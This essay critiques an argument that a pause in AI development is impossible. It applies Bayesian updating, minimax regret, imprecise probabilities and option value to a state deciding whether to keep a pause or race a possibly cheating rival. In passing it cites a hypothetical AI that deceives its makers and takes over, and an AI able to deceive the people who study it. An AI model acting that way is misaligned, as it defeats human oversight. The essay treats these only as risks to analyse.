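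Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two analysts in a government that has paused disagree about whether the rival is secretly racing. The trusting analyst puts the chance at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the suspicious one puts it at 60 per cent, or 3 to 2.

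Suppose a trusting analyst puts the odds that a rival is cheating at 1 to 9, and a suspicious analyst puts them at 3 to 2. If they learn that the rival has bought a few more chips than expected, which is 1.1 times as likely if it is cheating as if it is not, their odds become 1.1 to 9 and 3.3 to 2. If they instead get a credible account from inside a banned project, which is 20 times as likely if the rival is cheating, their odds become 20 to 9 and 60 to 2.

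| Evidence | Trusting analyst | Suspicious analyst |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.1 | 11% | 62% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 | 69% | 97% |

After the weak clue, the analysts disagree as much as before, and each estimate mostly reflects the analyst's temperament. After the strong clue, both think the rival is probably cheating. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise their estimates to about 98 and 99.8 per cent.

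Even if each clue is weak, enough of them together can still end the disagreement. Thirty-two independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together count for slightly more than one clue with a ratio of 20. Evidential screening therefore has to limit the combined strength of all the obtainable evidence, as the formal definition in the companion essay does.

If the argument holds, the evidence is consistent with a wide range of values. The econometrician Charles Manski calls a quantity partially identified when data can narrow it to a range, the identification region, but not to a single value. For the two analysts, that region might run from 10 to 60 per cent. An estimate of 35 per cent would look more precise, but the evidence would give no reason to choose it over any other value in the region.

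### How far apart two frameworks can stay

The essay argues that averaging over many hypotheses, including moderate ones, may not limit the influence of extreme views. It draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. Each extra bit of length halves the hypothesis's starting probability. The length depends on the programming language, and the essay treats a worldview as a kind of language. A story in which an AI deceives its makers and then takes over might be short in a language suited to Yudkowsky's concepts but long and clumsy in one suited to Bostrom's. Switching languages could therefore favour a whole cluster of high-risk hypotheses over a cluster of low-risk ones, and the moderate hypotheses would reinforce whichever cluster was favoured.

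The main theorem puts a lower limit on the resulting disagreement. Let H be the chance of catastrophe according to the high-risk cluster and L the chance according to the low-risk one. Suppose that one framework favours the high-risk cluster by at least m bits more than all the evidence could take away, and that the other favours the low-risk cluster by the same margin. Leaving out a small correction for hypotheses in neither cluster, the two overall estimates must differ by at least

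(H − L) × (1 − 2/(1 + 2ᵐ))

If H is 80 per cent and L is 5 per cent, a margin of one bit keeps the estimates at least 25 percentage points apart, for example at 30 and 55 per cent. A margin of five bits keeps them about 70 points apart, nearly the full 75-point gap between H and L.

The author insists that this doesn't let people pick any number they like, because the length of the translation between two frameworks limits how far their priors can differ. A program that translates one framework's language into the other's can express the same hypotheses in both, adding only a fixed amount to their length. The prior odds of those hypotheses can therefore differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, where c is the combined length in bits of the translators in the two directions. But this limit is very loose. Even if c were only 10, the odds could differ by a factor of 1,024, enough for one framework to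 assign a probability of about 97 per cent and the other about 3 per cent, and a real translator would surely be much longer.

The same evidence can also push people in opposite directions. In the companion essay's example, a company releases an AI model that finds many previously unknown security holes in software. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities are outrunning control and raises their estimate of doom, while someone with the other outlook thinks the release will alert governments to the danger and lowers theirs. A pause would produce plenty of cases like this. If the rival published a lot of safety research, a trusting analyst would take it as a sign of good faith and a suspicious one would take it as cover.

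The author models the gap between two such people as a random walk, with some observations widening it and others narrowing it. If most observations widen the gap, the two may never agree. If fewer than half do, they will eventually agree, but it can take a long time. Suppose their odds differ by a factor of 16, which is four bits, and each observation moves the gap by a tenth of a bit. If 40 per cent of observations widen the gap, closing it takes about 200 observations on average. At 49 per cent, it takes about 2,000. The author says agreement would therefore come far too late to matter for policy. That may be true, but it depends on how often observations arrive and how many are ambiguous, and the author measures neither.

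Governments also do not need the two analysts' odds to converge. The suspicious analyst's odds were 13.5 times the trusting one's at the start, and they still are after both strong clues. But by then their estimates are 99.8 and 98 per cent, and no sensible policy depends on that difference.

### What the theorem assumes

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls the rival's breach probability "provably unknowable", but the mathematics doesn't show this. The appendix to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* defines evidential screening as a property that an estimation problem has if the available evidence satisfies a certain limit. The theorem assumes that screening holds, and proves that people whose starting points are far enough apart will stay apart if the evidence is too weak to bring them together. This result is useful to have in exact form but not very surprising.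 Because the theorem assumes the evidence is that weak, it doesn't establish whether this is true of the evidence about a particular rival.

A splice program matches every observation so far and then departs from the pattern. Anyone can write one for anything, so such programs don't fill the gap in the argument. For example, a program could say that an asteroid will follow its predicted orbit until next March and then swerve. It would fit all the observations to date and need only a little more code than a program without the swerve. Astronomers ignore it because no physics they take seriously would produce a swerve. Deception by a rival deserves more attention, since states do deceive each other. But that is a judgement about how states behave and what they can hide, so evidence from other treaties and other secret projects is relevant to it.

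A commenter on the companion essay made a broader objection, that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could resolve the dispute about AI doom with the information available today, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations atom by atom as they built superintelligence. Aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit could use physics and geology to work out what would happen if one the size of the Moon were heading straight for them. In the same way, the commenter argued, people who argue about AI doom rely on models that can be tested against the plentiful evidence we already have about algorithms, economics and geopolitics.

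The author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would know the mechanism. On AI, the author replied that even a large amount of data is useless unless it discriminates between the hypotheses. If a story that ends in doom and a story in which institutions keep AI safe both predict exactly what we have seen so far, the likelihood ratio is 1, and unlimited computing power can't supply the missing evidence.

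This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, since a simulator would still need to know which laws and starting conditions to simulate. It is less convincing as a description of the real dispute. The author concedes in the same reply that frameworks differ in how accurately they predict some aspects of the record. Every such difference moves the likelihood ratio away from 1, and small differences add up if they are independent. The commenter probably overstates how much anyone could settle by reasoning alone, but the author has to show that rival views predict all the same observations, and offers only invented examples.

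The companion essay also makes an argument about definitions. People often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a finite time, because people might recover the year after the observer stops looking. The author proves that any test that produces a result after a finite time must misclassify some futures, and that making the test more accurate requires information that neither computation nor data can supply.

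That problem hardly affects q, because somebody could in principle check whether the rival carried out a banned training run before 2030. It is much more serious for claims that a lead can never be overturned or that subordination will never end, because these are claims about the whole future. If vagueness about permanence makes a numerical probability of doom meaningless, it also makes a numerical probability of permanently losing sovereignty meaningless, and the case against pausing depends on that probability.

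### From an unknown probability to a decision to race

Even if nobody can estimate q, it doesn't follow that a state should race. The essay uses minimax regret to conclude that it should, on the grounds that a state that pauses and loses would regret it far more than a state caught cheating would regret its punishment. This is weaker than the essay's claim that pausing is "robustly dominated", because a state could reject a dominated option without comparing regrets.

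The essay also holds that pausing is rational only for a state that can be confident that q is very close to zero. That depends on the payoffs. Let a be what a state gains by pausing instead of racing if the rival pauses too, and b what it loses by pausing if the rival races. If both are positive, pausing has the higher expected payoff when

q < a / (a + b)

This gives the earlier thresholds of 25 per cent for the hare-and-stag table and 89 per cent for Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The threshold falls to 1 per cent only if b is 99 times a. For a state in that position, the author is right that not knowing q is a powerful reason against pausing alone. A state with a threshold of 89 per cent would still prefer to pause if it knew only that q was between 10 and 60 per cent. If a is negative, the state would rather race even against a rival that has stopped, so q makes no difference.

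Calling uncertainty itself "anti-cautious" seems misleading. A state that doesn't know its rival's intentions is exposed, but how much exposure it should accept depends on the payoffs.

The essay also treats the rival as predictable when claiming that everyone will defect, but as unpredictable when claiming that no one can rely on a pause. It argues that racing is the only rational choice and that every state knows the others face the same incentives. A state that believed this would expect a rational rival to race and would put q close to 1. But if the rival's conduct really is unknowable, nobody can be sure that its leaders will follow the argument. They might fear losing control of the technology, or doubt that they could keep the project secret.

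The most serious difficulty is that r, the probability of ruin, is unknowable too. The companion essay developed its theory for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the theory must apply to r. If pausing is a bet on an unknowable q, then racing is a bet on an unknowable r, and the racer is staking everyone's survival, including their own.

Yet the essay's comparison of the options leaves out r. It uses only the chance that the rival secretly defects, the chance that its defection succeeds, the value of winning, the penalty for getting caught, and the value of the status quo. The author assumes that winning is worth more than the status quo and the risk of punishment. But when the winner might be ruined too, the value of winning is (1 − r)V − rD, as given earlier. If ruin is four times as bad as winning is good, this value is positive when r is below 20 per cent and negative when r is above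 it. By the author's own standard, nobody can canonically say which side of 20 per cent r is on, so the assumption requires the sort of knowledge that the author says nobody can have.

Decisions may still be possible without a settled value of r or q. Bostrom, as discussed in the companion essay, doesn't claim to know the chance of doom, but works out the best course for values from 1 to 99 per cent. A government could do the same for r and q, and check whether its choice changes anywhere in the range consistent with the evidence.

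### If the AI is the winner

A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* raised the same difficulty, arguing that the winner of the race might be an AI, with humans extinct or permanently powerless. In that case, a state that broke the pause would lose along with everyone else, so it would have no temptation to cheat. The commenter added that a pause could lower this risk over time, as people learn to manage the technical and social problems. Lowering the risk is different from learning more about a risk that stays the same.

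The first point can change the result of the repeated game, in which a decisive win was worth 100 and continued mutual pausing 30. If the winning system has a 15 per cent chance of bringing ruin, valued at −400, the win is worth 85 − 60 = 25 on average. Even a state certain to win undetected would then do better to keep to the pause.

The author replied that the essay doesn't depend on disbelieving in extinction, and accepted that V becomes a lottery if victory could bring devastation. But the author argued that the danger of misalignment makes a pause harder to keep, because nobody can tell whether a rival is using its computers to make AI safe or to win. The commenter had suggested that states could verify a pause simply, if painfully, by building no advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that factories and data centres are easier to check than software, but answered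 that the threshold is a level of capability, which a breakthrough in method might reach with less computing power.

The author replied that the size of the falling risk would still be non-canonical, and that more time would produce more disagreement about whether the pause was working. This may be true, but a risk can fall without anyone agreeing on by how much. A weak layer in the snow gains strength whether or not forecasters can measure it. But a state can't decide when to stop pausing without some agreed measure, and the author ends the reply by saying that the biggest question is whether progress on alignment is measurable.

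The end of a pause may be its most dangerous period. The commenter pointed out that the old problem comes back once people nearly know how to build the technology safely. The formula for the value of winning shows why. If ruin is four times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 30 per cent risk of ruin values winning at −0.5V and has no reason to cheat. If the pause cuts the risk to 10 per cent, winning is worth +0.5V. A pause that makes the technology safer therefore makes breaking the pause more attractive, and states would have to agree on how to finish together.

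The author also worries in the exchange that a pause selects for recklessness, because careful states stop and whoever carries on will probably cut every corner to cross the threshold first. As with the man on thin ice who sprints because Bob might, racing to beat such a rival reduces the danger of ruin only if the careful state is safer by a wide enough margin and its racing stops the reckless project.

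### The ratchet

The last step of the argument is meant to show that the danger already exists. Once a state has begun to cheat, each advance leaves less work before the threshold, so continuing becomes more tempting. Every state knows that the others face the same temptation. The author infers that the probability that some adversary has already started can only rise, and that cooperation fails at later stages first, then at earlier ones, until every state has to defect today.

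The chance that someone has started by a given date never falls as the date moves later, but this is true of any event and doesn't show that the chance becomes large. A 2 per cent chance of a first breach every year gives a total of 18 per cent after ten years, but if the yearly chance starts at 2 per cent and halves each year, the total never reaches 4 per cent. A government's actual suspicion can also fall after a year in which cheating would probably have been detected and nothing turned up.

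Cooperation unravels backwards in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round. Both players defect in the last round because nothing comes after it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known final round, this reasoning has no starting point. It also fails in a stag hunt with a known final round, because a state that expects its rival to pause in that round would rather pause as well.

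It is more plausible that a state that has secretly done 90 per cent of the work would want to finish. It needs only the last 10 per cent to win, and it has already run most of the risk of discovery. But if it fears that the system could bring ruin, it is also closer to building what it fears, and the work already done does not make the last step any safer.

### Precursors agreed in advance

The companion essay offers a solution that the pause essay leaves aside. People with rival frameworks can agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Another, from public health, is sustained transmission between humans, without which a new virus can't cause a pandemic. Both sides must also agree on whether the event should raise or lower their estimates. Otherwise they will only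 argue about what it meant, as they would over the model that found security holes.

If they manage this, screening fails, because the event and its absence both count as evidence and the estimates can converge. The author calls the idea a best guess and says it isn't new. Competing laboratories and commentators could do the same without a treaty, by agreeing on what a test result would mean before anyone runs the test.

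The same method could apply to q. Before a pause begins, the trusting analyst and the suspicious one could write down what signs of cheating they would expect, such as an undeclared data centre or the sudden disappearance of leading researchers from public life, and how strongly each should count. They could also agree on how much a year without such signs should reassure them. If they can do this, the uncertainty about q can be reduced, because evidence obtainable before the decision would narrow it.

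Reliable warning signs will be harder to find for a rival than for a virus. A virus must spread between people to cause a pandemic, and it can't hide that spread because people are watching for it. A government can hide a secret project by keeping its researchers in the public eye and spreading its computing over many small sites. Signs that merely tend to accompany such a project will lose much of their value once the rival knows that others are watching for them. The useful signs are those that a project couldn't do without, or could hide only at great expense.

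## Choosing between pausing and racing without probabilities

Suppose two states have agreed to pause, and one of them finds no warning sign that would show whether the other is keeping its word. It must still choose between keeping to the pause and racing in secret. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses one of them, minimax regret, to conclude that the state should race. That conclusion depends on which outcomes the essay includes.

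### The choice without ruin

This example uses invented payoffs. If the state keeps to the pause, its payoff is 0 if the rival complies and −100 if the rival races, because the state then loses its sovereignty. If the state races, its payoff is 50 if the rival complies and doesn't notice, −30 if the rival complies and catches the state cheating, and −25 if both race.

| | Rival complies, wouldn't notice | Rival complies, would notice | Rival races |
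|---|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| State races | 50 | −30 | −25 |

The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option in the same column. If the rival races, pausing has a regret of 75, because the state gets −100 when it could have had −25. If the rival complies and wouldn't have noticed the state racing, pausing has a regret of 50. Racing has a regret of 30 if the rival catches the state, and none otherwise. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, so the state races.

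Racing also wins under other rules. Maximin compares the worst payoffs, −100 for pausing and −30 for racing. Giving each column equal weight yields averages of about −33 for pausing and −2 for racing. The Hurwicz rule averages an option's best and worst payoffs, with more weight on the best for a more optimistic person. Racing wins however optimistic the state is, because its best and worst payoffs are both higher than those of pausing.

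Contrary to the essay's claim, racing still doesn't dominate pausing, because pausing is better by 30 if the rival complies and would notice a breach. If a complying rival were certain to notice, pausing would have the higher expected payoff whenever q was below about 29 per cent. The essay's author concedes in a footnote that the argument is contestable if the punishment is something like a nuclear war. With these payoffs, the punishment need not be that severe, since minimax regret favours pausing whenever it is worse than −75.

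### Adding ruin

The table leaves out the possibility that the technology is ruinous. We can include that possibility and keep the table small by assuming that nobody ever catches a cheat, and that everyone loses D if anyone builds a ruinous technology.

| | Rival complies, technology safe | Rival complies, technology ruinous | Rival races, technology safe | Rival races, technology ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
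| State pauses | 0 | 0 | −100 | −D |
| State races | 50 | −D | −25 | −D |

The largest regret from pausing is still 75. But if the rival complies and the technology is ruinous, a state that races causes a disaster that pausing would have prevented, and its regret is D. Minimax regret therefore favours pausing once D is above 75. Subordination is a loss of 100 in this example, so even a state that would rather be ruined than subordinated might have to pause under the essay's own rule.

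Despite its reputation for extreme caution, maximin favours racing here if D is below 100 and produces a tie if D is 100 or more. Pausing can't guarantee the state anything better than −D, because the rival may build the ruinous technology anyway. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, that it depends only on the payoffs in the worst state of the world, however low they are. They show that if payoffs in some states of the world are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those bad states is consistent with the axioms that otherwise characterise maximin. The example comes close to this, because pausing and racing have the same payoff if the rival builds a ruinous technology. If that case is ignored, the worst payoffs are −100 for pausing and −D for racing, so maximin favours pausing whenever D is above 100.

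With equal weights, the state pauses if D is above 125 and races if it is below. If D is 1,000, for example, pausing averages −275 and racing about −494. If D is 60, pausing averages −40 and racing about −24.

Equal weighting implicitly assigns probabilities, setting both r and q at 50 per cent. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. If D is 150, equal weights on the four columns favour pausing. But if the analyst splits each column in which the rival races into open and secret racing, without changing any payoffs, the rival races in four of the six columns and equal weights favour racing.

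The Hurwicz rule favours racing however large D is, unless the state is a complete pessimist. When D is above 100, both options have the same worst payoff, −D, so the choice depends on their best payoffs, which are 50 for racing and 0 for pausing. The rule does not count how many columns lead to ruin, though racing does so in two and pausing in only one.

| Rule | Without ruin | D = 60 | D = 1,000 |
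|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Race | Race | Pause |
| Maximin | Race | Race | Tie |
| Equal weights | Race | Race | Pause |
| Hurwicz, with some optimism | Race | Race | Race |

To fill in this table, the state had to decide how bad ruin is compared with subordination, but it did not have to estimate the rival's intentions. People disagree about that comparison at least as much as they do about q.

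### How good the case for minimax regret is

The statistician Abraham Wald brought worst-case rules into statistics in the 1940s by treating a decision under uncertainty as a game against nature. Preparing for the worst makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever you lose. It is harder to justify against nature, which has no aims, or against a rival who would also be harmed by a disaster. Savage (1972) noted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that Wald offered no argument for his rule beyond saying that it might appeal to some people.

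Savage developed the version based on regret, though he preferred to call it "loss" because he thought "regret" was too charged with emotion. According to Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, Savage's main objection to maximin, which applies the rule to payoffs, was that it could lead someone to ignore even extensive information.

In the example, suppose D is 1,000 and the state can run a test that reveals whether the technology is ruinous but lowers the state's payoff by 1. A state using maximin would refuse the test, because the rival might still ruin everyone, and the worst payoff would then be −1,001 instead of −1,000. A state using minimax regret would run the test, then race if the technology was safe and pause if it wasn't, and its regret could never be more than 1. However, Sadler notes that Giovanni Parmigiani, in a later paper, accused minimax regret of the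 same flaw.

Savage didn't think anyone could defend minimax regret for every case. He imagined people in the early 1950s being offered an even-money bet that American cars would stop using internal combustion engines by 1970. Under the rule, they would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have been happy to bet against the change.

Savage found the rule acceptable mainly when its largest possible loss is small. Someone who follows it can then tell a critic that, whatever happens, she can't lose much. He thought such cases were common because people can often make an easy observation before they act. In the example with D at 1,000, the largest regret from pausing is 75, which is three-quarters of the cost of subordination. If the uncertainty is irreducible, no such observation is available. Savage's defence is therefore weakest in the situation where the essay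 uses the rule. In a new preface to his book, written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

The coin toss matters too, because Savage's version of minimax regret allows people to randomise. In the table without ruin, a state that races with a probability of 5/7 has a largest expected regret of about 21, compared with 30 if it races for certain. The essay's argument would therefore lead a state to keep to the pause with a probability of about 29 per cent. With ruin in the table, the state should race with a probability of 75/(75 + D), or about 7 per cent if D is 1,000. Few governments would randomise a decision like this, so the rest of the example assumes that they choose one option outright.

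Minimax regret also gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one. If D is 1,000, it favours pausing even when the chance of ruin is one in a million, although racing against a complying rival would then almost certainly gain the state 50. A one-in-a-million chance of a secret rival programme also gives pausing a regret of 75. Savage had in mind possibilities that do not "in common sense seem nearly incredible". Deciding which possibilities are credible enough to include is a judgement about probability, and it can determine which option the rule favours. Someone who dismisses ruin would use the first table, while dismissing secret racing would leave only the columns in which the rival complies.

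Economists still recommend the rule for less strategic problems. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio propose it for climate policy, where models disagree in ways that more data may not resolve. It lets a planner compare policies without deciding how much weight each model deserves. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) presents the econometrics of partial identification to philosophers worried about acting on theories that the evidence can't decide between. A government can use the same method for r and q together.

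### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

Suppose D is 60, so that minimax regret favours racing, and an adviser suggests that the state instead pause and hand its computing centres to an international institute that studies the danger. If the rival complies, the outcome is worth 0 if the technology is safe and 20 if it is ruinous, because the state earns credit for exposing the danger. If the rival races, the outcome is worth −120 if the technology is safe, because the state has given away its means of catching up, and −60 if it is ruinous.

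| | Largest regret without the new option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 75 | 75 |
| Race | 60 | 80 |
| Pause and hand over | not available | 95 |

Handing over the computing centres has the largest regret of the three options, so the state rejects it. But adding that option makes the state pause instead of race, even though the payoffs from pausing and racing haven't changed. If the rival complies and the technology is ruinous, the new option raises the best available payoff from 0 to 20, and so raises the regret of racing from 60 to 80.

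*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) points out that adding an option that is worse than another in every column leaves the other options' regrets unchanged, because the added option is never the best in any column. In the paper's example, someone choosing between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets shouldn't care that she could also burn the money. The adviser's option does change the regrets, because it beats both of the others in one column.

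People are less consistent than the rule. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36 per cent of people chose a nice pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another group an ugly pen as well, 46 per cent chose the nice one. Officials might sway a cabinet in the same way by putting a bad proposal next to the one they favour.

Some defenders of minimax regret don't see this sensitivity as a defect. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses it to identify ambiguity from behaviour, inferring that someone lacks settled probabilities if an irrelevant option changes her choice. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, report a more practical defence of regret from Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who think decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives.

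That is a reasonable wish for an official who will face an inquiry, but a weak basis for choosing between ruin and subordination, because whoever lists the options can change the answer. The list may also change over time. Suppose the institute was willing to take the computing centres last year but no longer is. The state pauses if it counts that missed opportunity and races if it doesn't. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, say it isn't clear whether such forgone opportunities belong on the list.

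### How likely a breach has to be

The same payoffs can show how much a state needs to know about q if it is willing to use probabilities. Suppose first that r doesn't depend on how many states are racing. If the rival complies, pausing avoids an expected loss of rD from ruin but gives up an expected gain of 50(1 − r), so it is better than racing by rD − 50(1 − r). If the rival races, ruin is equally likely either way, and pausing is worse by 75(1 − r). Putting these two amounts into the earlier threshold, a / (a + b), shows that pausing has the higher expected payoff if q is below

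q* = (rD − 50(1 − r)) / (rD + 25(1 − r))

If r is 15 per cent and D is 1,000, q* is 107.5/171.25, or about 63 per cent, so the state should keep to the pause even if it thinks the rival is slightly more likely than not to be cheating. If r is 5 per cent, q* is about 3 per cent when D is 1,000 and 86 per cent when D is 10,000.

| | D = 300 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5% | Always race | 3% | 86% |
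| r = 10% | Always race | 45% | 93% |
| r = 15% | 4% | 63% | 96% |

Where the table has "always race", q* is below zero, so the state would race even against a rival that is certain to comply.

With these payoffs, the essay's claim that q must be very close to zero holds only for a narrow range of r. If D is 1,000, q* lies between 0 and 5 per cent only when r is between about 4.8 and 5.1 per cent. If r is lower, pausing is not better even when the rival is certain to comply, and if r is higher, the state can tolerate a larger risk of a breach.

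A range for q can also be enough. Suppose D is 1,000 and the two analysts put q at 10 and 60 per cent. If r is 15 per cent, both estimates are below the threshold of 63 per cent, so both analysts should recommend pausing. If r is 5 per cent, both estimates are above the threshold of 3 per cent, so both should recommend racing. Their disagreement matters only if r is between about 5.5 and 14 per cent.

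Surveys of AI researchers don't settle the decision, because the researchers' estimates of r vary over roughly the range in which the decision changes. In this example, studying the technology would often be more useful to a government than spying on its rival. It could also be easier, because a technology doesn't try to deceive the people who study it, unless it is an AI system capable of deception.

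### If a second racer makes ruin more likely

So far r has been the same however many states race, but a second project can add to the danger. If each project has an independent 15 per cent chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is about 28 per cent.

This changes the comparison when the rival races. Joining the race still gives the state a chance to avoid subordination, which is worth about 67 after accounting for the chances of ruin. But it also makes ruin about 13 percentage points more likely, an expected loss of about 128 if D is 1,000. The state therefore does better to pause even if it is certain the rival is racing. Pausing is also better if the rival complies, so q no longer matters.

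The argument holds even if the projects' risks are not fully independent. If r is 15 per cent for a single project and D is 1,000, pausing is better whatever the rival does, as long as a second racer raises the chance of ruin above about 22 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk per project, two independent projects have about a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin, and q* rises only from 3 to 9 per cent. Most states would still race unless they trusted their rival a great deal.

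### Using a range of probabilities

Suppose a government can only narrow r to between 5 and 15 per cent and q to between 10 and 60 per cent. Philosophers call such a set of estimates imprecise probabilities, and some compare it to a committee in which each member has definite opinions. The table gives the expected payoffs for the four members with the most extreme combinations of views. D is 1,000, and r is again the same whether one state races or both.

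| Member's view | Pausing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| r = 5%, q = 10% | −14.5 | −9.6 |
| r = 5%, q = 60% | −87.0 | −45.3 |
| r = 15%, q = 10% | −23.5 | −113.9 |
| r = 15%, q = 60% | −141.0 | −145.8 |

The two members who think ruin is less likely prefer racing, and the other two prefer pausing. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss several rules for such cases. The Liberal rule permits any option that some member considers best, so it permits both pausing and racing. The Maximal rule forbids an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it, so it also permits both. The Conservative rule permits only what every member considers best, so the government has no permissible option.

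Other rules do rank the two options. A cautious government could compare the lowest expected payoff of each, which narrowly favours pausing (−141.0) over racing (−145.8). If it also gives weight to the highest expected payoff, as the Hurwicz rule does, it races once that weight is above about 49 per cent. Minimax regret favours pausing more clearly. Across the members' opinions, the expected payoff of pausing is at most about 42 lower than that of racing, while the expected payoff of racing is up to about 90 lower than that of pausing.

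This is close to the essay's own method, which minimises the largest expected regret over everything the evidence leaves open. Including r as well as q reverses the result, at least when ruin is ten times as bad as subordination.

Savage also adapted minimax regret to groups whose members hold different probabilities. For each option, the group finds the largest loss any member expects from it compared with the option that member prefers, then chooses the option for which this loss is smallest. Suppose the trusting and suspicious analysts agree that r is 10 per cent and D is 1,000. The suspicious one thinks pausing is 18.5 worse for the state than racing, and the trusting one thinks racing is about 43 worse than pausing, so they pause. They would still pause if nine analysts were suspicious and only one was trusting. Savage recognised that this is undemocratic, because the choice depends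 on the range of opinions and not on how many people hold each one.

Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that most of these rules let one or two extreme estimates determine the choice. A policy's good performance on all the moderate estimates doesn't count in its favor.

### Settling for good enough

Robust satisficing is meant to give those moderate estimates more influence. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. It is popular among analysts who study deep uncertainty, their term for situations where they can list the possibilities but can't agree on how likely they are.

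Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. They simulated an economy whose behaviour depended on many uncertain quantities, and tested the policies on 1,611 sets of values for those quantities rather than on a best guess for each. They then mapped the conditions in which the tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone. A government could make a similar map for pausing and racing, with r on one axis and q on the other.

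Suppose an option is good enough if its expected payoff is no worse than −100, the payoff from certain subordination. Three of the four committee members above would accept pausing, and only two would accept racing. If each member voted for their favourite, the options would tie at two votes each. Robust satisficing breaks the tie in favour of pausing because the member who puts r at 5 per cent and q at 60 per cent prefers racing but would also accept pausing.

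The result depends on the standard the government sets. If it requires an expected payoff of at least −10, only one member finds racing acceptable and none finds pausing acceptable. If it requires at least −50, each option is acceptable to two members. Calling an outcome "good enough" can therefore hide a decision about how much risk to accept, and the government should explain that decision before it counts how many members accept each option.

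Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. One advantage is that similar options don't split the vote. For example, six out of ten committee members might prefer pausing to racing. If the government offers a one-year pause and a two-year pause, and each attracts three first-choice votes, racing wins with four. With approval voting, most supporters of one pause would probably accept the other too, so how the government divides up the options matters less.

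This works only if the standard for acceptability stays fixed. RAND's analysts have usually measured success by regret, which changes with the available options. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a mistake when judging catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people discovered it had become unavoidable. Similarly, in the table with ruin, if the rival builds a ruinous technology, the state's regret is zero whatever it did, even though everyone is ruined.

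Robust satisficing may also depend on hidden probabilities. The government can count the votes of four committee members, but a real range contains infinitely many combinations of r and q. If the government weights them all evenly, pausing meets the standard of −100 in about 85 per cent of them and racing in about 71 per cent. But an even weighting is hard to distinguish from a probability distribution. It implies an average r of 10 per cent and an average q of 35 per cent, which the government could have used to calculate expected payoffs from the start. Those payoffs also favour pausing, by about 12.

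One possible answer, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that the evidence may be too poor to justify any precise estimate, so that the range itself is the correct opinion. The weights would then measure how widely an option is acceptable, not how likely each committee member is to be right. If instead exactly one member were right and the government didn't know which, the even spread would be a probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this answer will persuade, and they find the objection harder to escape when the count is over possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. A government that counted the futures in which a pause turned out well would be treating them as about equally likely, even if it denied having a probability for q.

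## The value of waiting when a rival may move first

So far, we have assumed that the state chooses only once between pausing and racing. In practice, a state that pauses this year can still build next year, but it can't undo building a ruinous technology. Keeping the choice open has what economists call option value, which gives even a state that doesn't mind risk a reason to wait.

Suppose building now is equally likely to yield +100 or −80, so it is worth 10 on average. Suppose the state could instead wait one period, learn which outcome it would get, and build only if it is the good one. If payoffs one period away are worth 90 per cent as much as payoffs now, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. A state that compared building now only with never building would build now and give up 35.

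*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) worked out this idea for wild land. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can develop it later, but it can't undo the development. The chance of learning what the wilderness is worth therefore gives the government more reason to wait. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment also found that waiting has a positive option value when a decision is irreversible and its payoff is uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two approaches are related.

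### What the state can learn by waiting

This value depends on an opportunity to learn as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility, as the OECD points out in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis. If the state in the example learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same gamble one period later, now worth 9 instead of 10. So if its uncertainty can't be reduced, the state gains no option value from waiting and might as well decide today.

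Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is not conclusive, though. Suppose a test gives the right answer with probability a, and the state builds only after a good result. Waiting is then worth 0.45 × (100a − 80(1 − a)), which is more than 10 once a is above about 57 per cent. When there is no rival, a test only a little more accurate than a coin toss is therefore enough to justify a delay.

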